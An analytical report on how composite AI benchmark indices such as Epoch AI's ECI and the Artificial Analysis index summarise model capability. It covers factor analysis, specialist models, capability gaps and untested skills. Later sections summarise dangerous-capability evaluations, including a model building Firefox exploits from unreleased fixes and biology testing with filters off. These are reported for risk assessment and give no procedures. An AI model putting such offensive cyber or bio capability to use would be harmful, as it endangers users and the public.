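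Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in 2025. The first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it is close to a simple average. Researchers call this kind of component a general factor.

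The second component was much smaller. These are the benchmarks with the largest weights in it:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carry out office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
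| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected from its overall level. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness."

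The second component in Epoch AI's principal component analysis (PCA) of benchmark scores is not a very secure finding. Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. PCA also needs a complete table, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. If those are often earlier or later versions of the same model, the estimates could make one developer's models look more alike than they are.

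How researchers handle missing scores can change the result. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* grouped Epoch AI's benchmarks by similarity, at first filling each gap with an average score. The benchmarks then clustered by release date, because that determined which models had taken them. When the paper compared each pair of benchmarks using only models that had taken both, the groups made more sense, though chess puzzles still landed beside tests of professional work and software engineering.

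Other data also support a second dimension, but not quite the same one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two dimensions predicted hidden scores better than one or three. Four of the top five models on their second dimension were Claude models, but that dimension contrasted coding and long documents with competition mathematics and web search, which is itself a task for agents. Their score table gives good reason to think that models differ in more than overall strength, but it doesn't show exactly what the second difference is.

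Scores in single fields make part of the pattern clearer. For its *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from its mathematics or software engineering scores alone. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models have been better at software engineering than their general ECI predicts. Their weakness in mathematics may be fading. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had Math ECIs within one point of their general scores, while earlier models had larger gaps.

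### How many factors are there?

Researchers were arguing about the number of dimensions before either composite existed in its present form. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. The same year, David Ilić found a single general factor. He and Gilles Gignac confirmed it in 2024 with 591 models on 12 tests, finding an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, since their models were far weaker than today's and most of the tests have saturated. But the disagreement has continued, and much of it comes from researchers' choices of data and methods.

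Researchers must choose a rule for deciding which factors are real. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce. The older Kaiser rule keeps any factor that explains more variation than a single average test does. Zhu reports that in 2026 Aviya Maimon's team found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using the Kaiser rule and a threshold for the total variation explained. In Zhu's own data, parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule each gave one factor.

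The ADeLe Team, researchers developing an alternative to benchmark totals, points out that factor analysis works from differences between models. If every model of a generation has a skill, or every model lacks it, that skill can't appear as a factor. Nearly all current models write grammatical English, for example, so grammar wouldn't appear as a factor even though almost every task requires it. The number of factors is therefore the number of ways a particular set of models differs on a particular set of tests, not the number of abilities the models have.

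Recent studies with large samples mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. In Zhu's data, the first principal component explained 79%.

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor is breaking up as developers build models that specialize in reasoning. On four benchmarks, he found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onward. The idea is plausible, but the second figure comes from just four models, so the first component would have to explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't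 confirm a second factor, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 shows little sign of a breakup.

The general factor is harder to interpret. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it often measures little more than model size. Large models do better on nearly everything, so researchers who leave size out of a factor analysis will find a dominant factor and label it capability. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training, have the opposite weakness. They account for size but assume every score is exact, so researchers who rely on them mistake quirks of particular tests for real abilities.

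Kearns combined the two approaches in what he calls a structured capabilities model. In it, size helps determine several capabilities, which in turn determine the benchmark scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, Kearns's model removed the dominant factor. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted unseen tests better than the scaling-law approach. Subtracting the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu's summary, so size explains some of the agreement between tests but far from all of it.

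Developers of leading models rarely publish model sizes, so Zhu subtracted the effect of release date instead. He extracted three factors, and the first one's share of common variance (the variation that benchmarks share with each other) fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change is wide, from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Later models also benefit from better data and training methods, so subtracting the effect of date removes genuine progress along with anything spurious. The adjusted share is more relevant for comparing models of the same age, and on this estimate one factor still dominates.

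### Two explanations for the general factor

A dominant factor could arise in two ways, which Greg Burnham of Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent." In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. They rise together only because customers want models that can do many things, so developers invest in all of them at once.

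Benchmark tables look nearly the same whether the deep or the contingent explanation is right, but the difference matters for untested tasks. A high composite is good evidence that a model will also do well on an unfamiliar task if the deep explanation is right. If the contingent one is right, it is good evidence only for the kinds of tasks developers have been working on.

Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. He thinks the large sums developers spend on specialized training tasks could be stronger evidence, since developers would have less reason to buy these tasks if skills transferred freely. But this spending isn't conclusive either, because training on specialized tasks might also improve performance elsewhere.

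He suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders can't see what a model has been trained on, so it is hard for them to know what counts as unusual. Another approach, discussed later, is to give every model the same practice on a test before comparing them. Both explanations are probably partly right. Pretraining gives a model some ability in almost every field, while post-training is more likely to produce uneven gains.

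### When people take the same tests

The strongest argument against a single scale comes from comparing people with AI models. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI and can usually tell where the ball will land in VPCT, but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions such as those in GPQA. Many AI models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the visual tasks.

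The ECI formula can't represent an average person who beats a model at puzzles but loses to it at graduate-level science. In the formula, the expected score on every benchmark rises with capability, so whoever has the higher capability should do better on all of them. If the person is above the model on the scale, the formula wrongly predicts that the person will win at the science. If the person is below, it wrongly predicts that the model will win at the puzzles. No choice of benchmark difficulties or slopes can fix this.

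In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI published a version of the ECI with four abilities instead of one. They treated nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. Their formula is roughly this:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)

Here g is the score from random guessing, C₁ to C₄ are the test-taker's four abilities, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The loadings, a₁ to a₄, determine how much each ability counts on that benchmark. A puzzle test can have a large loading on one ability and a science exam on another, so a person can score higher than a model on the puzzle test but lower on the science exam.

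The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and VPCT.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** the GPQA science questions, FrontierMath, and tests of knowledge in chemistry and biology.
- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks such as software projects and remote freelance work.
- **Legacy question answering:** older tests that are now largely saturated.

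The leading models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge. On fluid intelligence, they were probably above the average person but still below experts. These results predate several major releases, including Claude Fable 5.2, and may already be out of date. The result for legacy question answering never reflected the leading models' ability, because nobody had run the tests that define that category on recent models.

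The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a single-axis version fitted to the same data. But the data included people and tests that people find easy, and a single axis can't fit those results. The improvement therefore doesn't show that comparing AI models with each other requires four axes.

The axes are also less certain than their names suggest. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the researchers estimated four abilities from an average of about six scores per test-taker. With the scores alone, repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that more expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones at everything, and that a new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, so some forecast dates for AI overtaking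 those groups moved by months or years.

The ADeLe Team avoids this instability by defining the skills in advance. Its method rates how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular science, and records how often a model succeeds at each level of demand. The team tested the resulting profiles on 15 models and on kinds of tasks it had not used to build them. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the profile gave the first a higher chance of success about 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The choice of 18 capabilities is a judgment, but it doesn't change with each new model.

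### What equal totals conceal

Even AI models with the same total can score very differently on a single benchmark. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting both had an ECI of 138.6. On mock problems for a school mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40% and o3-mini scored 64%. The formula predicts the same score for both, so the 24-point gap appears only in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. Extended thinking accounts for some of the gap, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on and an ECI of 138.3, scored only 47%.

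*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, a 2025 paper, measured how common such differences are. The researchers built BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with every question labeled by subject and required skill. They ran 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English questions and compared pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by at most 5 percentage points. The median difference in overall accuracy was only 1.24 points. When they averaged the size of the differences within each category, the median was 5.02 points by skill and 4.70 by subject.

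Some increase is unavoidable, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in a total but not in an average of their sizes, and chance adds a little more. But 29.5% of model pairs also switched order between science questions and questions about art and sports. For someone choosing between two similar models, the subject of the work can easily matter more than the difference in their total scores. The models tested were fairly small, so the exact figures may not hold for leading models.

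Averaging also hides differences inside a single benchmark. A biology test might consist mostly of questions about microbes, and a model that knows little about plants could still do well. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY to detect such cases. They divide a benchmark's questions into groups that a model handles in similar ways, and calculate the model's accuracy in each group. Each group then gets a weight:

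p ∝ w × exp(−((a − μ) / b)²)

In this formula, w is the group's share of the questions, a is the model's accuracy in the group, μ is its accuracy on the whole benchmark, and b reflects how widely the groups' accuracies typically vary. The weights p add up to 1. HARMONY is the entropy of these weights, −Σ p ln p, divided by its highest possible value. HARMONY is 1 if all groups have equal weight and close to 0 if one group has nearly all the weight.

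Low HARMONY is a useful warning that an average is unrepresentative, but high HARMONY doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything. Suppose a model averages 70% on a benchmark with four equally large groups of questions. If its accuracies are 86%, 84%, 82% and 28%, HARMONY is about 0.01. If they are 95%, 90%, 50% and 45%, HARMONY is above 0.99, although the model fails at least half of the questions in two groups. The second value is high because b grows with the spread.

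Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, and found large differences between benchmarks. When they removed questions from overrepresented groups, accuracy stayed about the same on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. A PubMedQA score therefore depends quite heavily on the mix of questions its designers happened to include, and a composite that used the benchmark would inherit that dependence.

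Totals can also conceal how dependable a model is. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, rewrote benchmark questions in several ways without changing their meaning. They define a question's accessibility as the share of wordings that a model answers correctly. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly however they are worded, and never gets the others right. Model B can answer every question, but only in 60% of wordings. Both average 60%, but they behave very differently over five attempts with different wordings:

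| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds | 60% | 99% |
| Chance that all five attempts succeed | 60% | 8% |

Model B is better for writing code if automatic tests can catch its mistakes and it can try again. Model A is better for answering customers who each ask only once, at least if the company can identify the questions the model gets wrong and send them to a person.

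Faghih and colleagues found milder versions of this trade-off in real models. They compared 118 pairs whose average accessibility differed by no more than 2 points. In 53% of them, one model was better when one success in five attempts was enough, and the other was better when all five had to succeed. That percentage overstates the trade-off because it counts even tiny differences, and when two models have equal averages, a model that gains on one measure will usually lose on the other. Both differences exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between two versions of Meta's Llama whose averages on MMLU were within 0.1 points. Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points better at succeeding every time, while Llama 3.1 8B was 9.3 points better at succeeding at least once.

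A change to a single model can also reduce its consistency across different wordings of a question much more than its average score. When Faghih and colleagues turned on extended thinking in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 3 points, but the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

Neither composite would reveal such a change. When Artificial Analysis repeats a test, it averages the runs, so a model that always solves the same half of the tasks gets the same component score as one that solves every task half the time. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI uses a model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. A high ECI is therefore better evidence of what a model can achieve under favorable conditions than of what a user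 will get every time.

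## Systems that excel in one field

General-purpose models with equal composite scores can differ by more than 20 points on a single test. The differences are even larger for specialists, systems that are strong in one field and weak, ordinary or untestable in others. A specialist can be among the best at its task and still rank near the bottom of a composite, or not appear in it at all.

### How composites score a specialist

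Suppose a model scores 90 in the coding category of the AA Index and 10 in each of the other three. Its total is (90 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 30, the same as for a model that scores 30 in every category. A company that only needs a model for coding should prefer the first one, but it can't tell that from the totals. A model with a perfect score in coding and zero everywhere else would get 25, one point less than Mistral Large 4. A model that solved every task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and nothing else would get 10.

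The ECI has no fixed weights, but it can treat a specialist in much the same way. Take five benchmarks that all have a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and a model that scores 0.9 on one of them and 0.2 on the other four. Because the five benchmarks have the same curve, the expected score σ(C) is the same on all of them, and the original ECI method's best fit is simply the average of the actual scores:

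- (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.34
- C = ln(0.34 / 0.66) ≈ −0.66

The formula assigns the same capability to the specialist and to a model that scores 0.34 on all five benchmarks. It predicts the second model's scores exactly, but its predictions for the specialist are 56 percentage points too low on the strong benchmark and 14 points too high on each of the other four.

Success on a hard benchmark helps a model's ECI mainly when its other results also indicate high capability. In this example, if the difficulty of the specialist's strong test rises from 0 to 2 and all the scores stay the same, the model's estimated capability falls from −0.66 to about −1.1. A capability that low is on the flat bottom of the harder test's curve. Moving the estimate back up to −0.66 would raise the expected score on that test only from about 4% to 7%, far below the 90% the model scored, and would make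 the predictions for the other four tests worse. The best overall fit therefore leaves the strong result almost entirely unexplained. Epoch AI's newer Bayesian method makes different assumptions about noise, but it gives similar answers here if the noise setting s is 0.10 on every test.

Epoch AI acknowledges that specialists "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain."

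Real data show milder specialization. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with their formula's predictions on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and GeoBench, which tests models on images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at coding and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two developers optimize for different skills. The predictions were otherwise fairly good, explaining 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But the data came from general-purpose models, so this doesn't show that the formula would work for a real specialist.

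Many specialized systems cannot be scored on the Artificial Analysis tests, which require a model to read instructions in English and, for most components, to write files or use software. A protein-structure model accepts a sequence of amino acids and returns a three-dimensional shape. A theorem prover may accept only statements in a formal language and return only proofs. Neither could attempt a question about a long business document.

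The ECI has no compulsory tests, but it requires at least four results between 10% and 90%. That rule can also exclude a specialist that can take every test. A model that scored 85% in mathematics and under 10% on everything else would have only one qualifying result. Leaving it out is more honest than publishing a number based on so little, but people who look only at the ranking won't learn from it that the model exists.

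### Small models that beat much larger ones

VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese social media company Weibo released in November 2025, is a specialist that can take ordinary tests. It has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, but Weibo reported that it beat DeepSeek-R1 by 74.4% to 70.0% on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On GPQA Diamond, which requires much more scientific knowledge, it scored 46.7%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%. An average of the two tests would put DeepSeek-R1 ahead by 10 points.

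VibeThinker would fare even worse on the current AA Index. None of the index's nine components is a mathematics competition, and most require long sequences of actions that the model was not designed to perform. A low total would fairly summarize its usefulness as an assistant, but would give almost no information about whether a school could run it cheaply as a mathematics tutor.

VibeThinker was unusually good at competition mathematics for its size, but it was never the best model overall at it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 94.6% on the same AIME problems three months earlier, and GPT-5.2 got all of them right in December 2025.

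The Tiny Recursive Model is smaller still, with 7 million parameters. Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published it in October 2025. It solves puzzles laid out as grids and is not a language model. It makes a first attempt at the answer, then repeatedly updates an internal working state and uses it to revise the answer. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark and 8% of those in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best general models of the time, scored 37% and 5%.

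The Tiny Recursive Model can't process questions written in words, so it couldn't be run on any of the tests in the AA Index. It also couldn't get an ECI, which requires results on at least four benchmarks, because it had results on only two puzzle benchmarks. Its lead over general models was brief. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and 54% on ARC-AGI-2.

These two cases support the common argument that there is little need to worry about specialists because general models soon overtake them. If they always did, a general index would miss a specialist's lead only briefly. But both specialists worked on short, checkable problems of the kind that developers of general models also train for. Biology is a harder test of the argument.

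### Specialists in biology

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Its developers trained it on genetic sequences from across the tree of life. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, and it can propose new sequences. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Evo 2 can't follow written instructions, so it would have no score on either composite.

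Biological models would be hard to grade even if an index accepted them. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a specialist protein model, and notes that computer-based tests of such models are often of limited value. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model produces more useful proteins, and checking whether it does requires laboratory work.

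The best comparisons between general and specialist models concern proteins. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tests how well models predict the next amino acid when given the beginning of a protein. Tu used 668 proteins from bacteria and similar microbes, all from families scientists have written little about, so that models couldn't rely on published descriptions. Tu then repeated the test with the amino acids shuffled. The difference in accuracy between the two tests measures what a model knows about real protein sequences.

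| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein specialist | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein specialist | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 14.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 2.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 0.9 |

Claude Fable 5.2 beat every openly available protein model that Tu tested. He concludes that Anthropic trained its recent models on protein sequences at scale, partly because those models, like the specialized protein models, did better on larger protein families. A composite score can reveal little about such a skill. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3 of the AA Index, but Fable 5.1 showed clear ability on Tu's test and GPT-6 Astra showed almost none.

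General models are still well behind at predicting the shapes of the hardest proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on proteins from CASP16, a structure-prediction competition. The agents could write programs but couldn't use other neural networks. Scores run from 0 to 100 and rise as more of the predicted structure matches the real one. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 56.9 when it could search databases of known proteins and 24.1 when it couldn't.

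With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's specialist model, on proteins that resembled a known structure. On proteins with no such match, they averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score. An average over all the proteins would hide this gap. The gap fits Ouyang's argument in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, although help from a database isn't the same as recall from training.

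General models do better at designing proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that an internal research model matched or beat specialists on many design tasks using only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets, though specialist models helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test. OpenAI also found that the models were still clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure.

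OpenAI's models are therefore good at designing proteins but almost unable to predict the next amino acid in Tu's test. Even in a composite score limited to protein biology, averaging could hide differences that matter to a researcher.

### Do general models replace specialists?

In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami found that biologists acknowledge using a language model in 17% of their preprints, nearly as often as they acknowledge specialist tools such as AlphaFold. This mostly shows that biologists have adopted a second kind of tool, rather than that general models are replacing specialist ones. Bogaart and colleagues say that biologists use language models for reading the literature, writing and coding, among other things, and AlphaFold could never do much of that work.

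Acknowledgments are also an imperfect measure of use. Some authors probably don't mention that a language model edited their text, while those who rely on a predicted structure have to say where it came from. Even a perfect count would show which tools biologists find useful, not which are more accurate.

General and specialist models increasingly work together. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and had succeeded on 14 of them in laboratory tests. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude did this by running specialist models that protein designers already use, including RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN. Anthropic gave Claude about 30,000 tokens of instructions on which tools to use, when to use them and how to filter the results. The run needed 12,500 hours on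 high-end AI chips.

An index score for Claude alone would not measure what the specialist models contributed, and those models had no index scores. A general model that is only average at biology may still let people use powerful biological tools they couldn't have operated before.

The objection that general models overtake specialists is partly right. They have overtaken small specialist models in mathematics and visual puzzles, and they are catching up or ahead on some protein tasks. But a general index is still not sufficient, because it doesn't show when a general model overtakes a specialist. Claude's score on Tu's test tripled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but its composite scores would have risen by much the same amount if Anthropic had left protein sequences out of the training data.

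### Why a single skill matters for safety

A model's danger in a particular field depends mainly on what it can do there. An AI system's knowledge of history doesn't help someone break into a computer network, and someone misusing a biological model doesn't need it to fill in forms. Suppose system A has a composite score of 60 but scores 20 on a test of some dangerous biological skill, while system B has a composite score of 30 but scores 90 on that test. A regulator who looked only at systems with a composite score above 50 would examine A and miss B.

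People who assess biological AI tools therefore look at each tool individually. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools this way and rated 13 of them "red", their category of most concern. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that protein design tools are still improving, but incrementally, and that coding agents have matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. A risk assessment has to consider the two developments together, because the agents make the specialist tools easier to run.

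Most of these tools come from outside the companies that composites track. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models, while well-funded companies dominate frontier language models. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, fewer than 3% of the biology models in its dataset have any safeguards against misuse, such as access controls or the removal of sensitive training data, though the most capable models tend to have more safeguards. Many biology models are probably harmless and need no safeguards, so the 3% figure doesn't measure how many are dangerous. But a policy that covers only models with high general scores would exclude nearly all biology models.

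Making and testing an organism designed on a computer takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so proposed safeguards extend beyond the models. According to the Hindustan Times, RAND researchers argue that no single safeguard is enough and recommend combining access restrictions with screening of materials and detection of misuse. NTI considers recent policy changes more consequential than the technical ones, and singles out the first serious bipartisan legislation in the United States to require screening of DNA orders.

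Evaluators take a similar approach to dangerous skills in general models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the nonprofit's biology tests of OpenAI's model with its content filters turned off. The model beat every previously tested model on three of four knowledge benchmarks and could carry out protein design workflows.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI bases on cyber capabilities rather than a general score. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

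### When a good total hides a weakness

Averaging can also make a model look stronger in a field than it is. This matters for open-weight models because people often use a general index to estimate when a capability that only proprietary models have now will be available for anyone to download.

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measured the overall gap between open-weight and proprietary models. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he uses one fixed version of Artificial Analysis' Progress Index and finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so the gap was about three months.

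In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on October 16. If both estimates are right, an analyst who applied the general gap to hacking would expect open-weight models to gain a given skill three or four months before they actually do.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because they come from different tests and methods. Raschka's dates also imply that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, after Epoch AI had published its estimate. The date matters a lot because Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out, and its lag grew by a day every day after that. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind on its release.

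Other estimates of the general gap also vary:

- Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* gives an earlier average of three months, or about 7 ECI points.
- Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated 4.4 months in September 2026 from METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

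The institute's range overlaps with Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity. Open-weight models may lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability, but showing this would require testing the same models on both at the same time.

The choice of general benchmarks can matter as much as the difference between fields. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune open-weight models more heavily toward public tests. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because there were only about 110 results across all 17 benchmarks.

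The gap also depends on what hardware a user has. Tom's Hardware notes that the best open-weight model able to run on a single server scored 10 points below the top model in Mozilla's comparison, and the best one for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and many people who can download a model that large have no practical way to run it themselves.

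An open-weight model can still be dangerous when it is several months behind the leading models. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, from Z.ai, published security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users. Working without human help in an isolated test environment, the model used the fixes to build attacks on six recent Firefox versions, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from a user who visited one of the model's web pages. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Google's Chrome, but they think a stronger model or better prompting might succeed.

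## Skills that no component tests

General indices often leave out specialist systems because those systems can't take most of the tests. An index can also miss a skill in the models it does score, because none of its components tests that skill. Coverage is the share of relevant skills that the components test. Test designers tend to avoid the same kinds of work for the same practical reasons, so benchmarks tend to have the same gaps, and adding more of them to an index often retests skills it already covers.

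### Why designers avoid some skills

Grading is a large part of the work of running a test. Artificial Analysis gives each model the 100 GDP.pdf tasks five times, which produces 500 answers. If a professional needed half an hour to grade each one, a single model would take 250 hours, and every new release would take another 250. The company uses a language model to grade the answers instead.

Most designers use an even cheaper scoring method, exact matching, in which software compares the model's answer with a stored one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 in *Measuring what Matters*. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, and 41% used nothing else. Only 13% used any human ratings.

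Designers also prefer tasks that a model can complete alone with a fixed set of materials, so that every model faces the same conditions. The scenarios in AA-Briefcase imitate business projects that last several weeks, but a model does each task in a separate run and never sees its own earlier work. For some later tasks, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same standard version of the earlier results. This is fair, since one early mistake could otherwise ruin everything after it, but the test can't measure whether a model notices and repairs mistakes it made earlier in the project.

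*JobBench* (2026) observes that recent workplace benchmarks choose their tasks mainly by economic value, which leaves little room for unpaid work such as caring for a relative. But economic value can't fully explain the gaps, because managers are well paid and do most of their work on computers, yet few benchmark tasks resemble what they do. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favor fields where they can easily write instructions and verify results.

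People who build composites then narrow the selection further, because they need tests that many models have taken. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, describes a composite for banking that weights each benchmark by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how well the benchmark separates the best models, how many recent models have taken it, and how new those models are. A test that separates the best models very well (0.9) but has values of 0.2 and 0.3 on the other two measures gets a weight of only 0.054. Hudson acknowledges that this puts specialized tests of banking rules at a disadvantage, even though a bank may need exactly those.

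### What the two indices leave out

The table shows whether the components of each composite test six kinds of skill. For the ECI, it uses Epoch AI's September 2026 list of 59 benchmarks. The current index uses 41, so a skill that no benchmark on the list tests is probably missing from the index too.

| Skill | AA Index 5.0.1 | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Languages other than English | Separate index only | None apparent |
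| Speech | Separate tests only | None apparent |
| Working with other people | None; models get no live contact or feedback | Partial: The Agent Company |
| Learning over weeks | None; models don't carry work over between tasks | Partial: EBR-bench |
| Goals that change during the work | None; instructions stay fixed | None apparent |
| Results on which experts disagree | Partial: AA-Briefcase | Partial: GDPval |

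Even separate multilingual tests can be narrow. Artificial Analysis' multilingual index covers 16 languages, including English, but uses about 400 multiple-choice questions in each. A model could do well on these and still write clumsy business letters in Swahili. Despite its name, Aider Polyglot, which is on the ECI list, tests programming languages.

The partial exceptions in the table also have limits. In The Agent Company, a model can message coworkers, but language models play the coworkers. Real colleagues forget things, go on vacation and disagree about instructions. EBR-bench uses a complex board game to test whether a model gets better with experience, and Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI struggled with it. But a game has fixed rules and a clear result, unlike most new jobs. EBR-bench is also one benchmark among dozens, so a poor result has little effect on a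 model's ECI.

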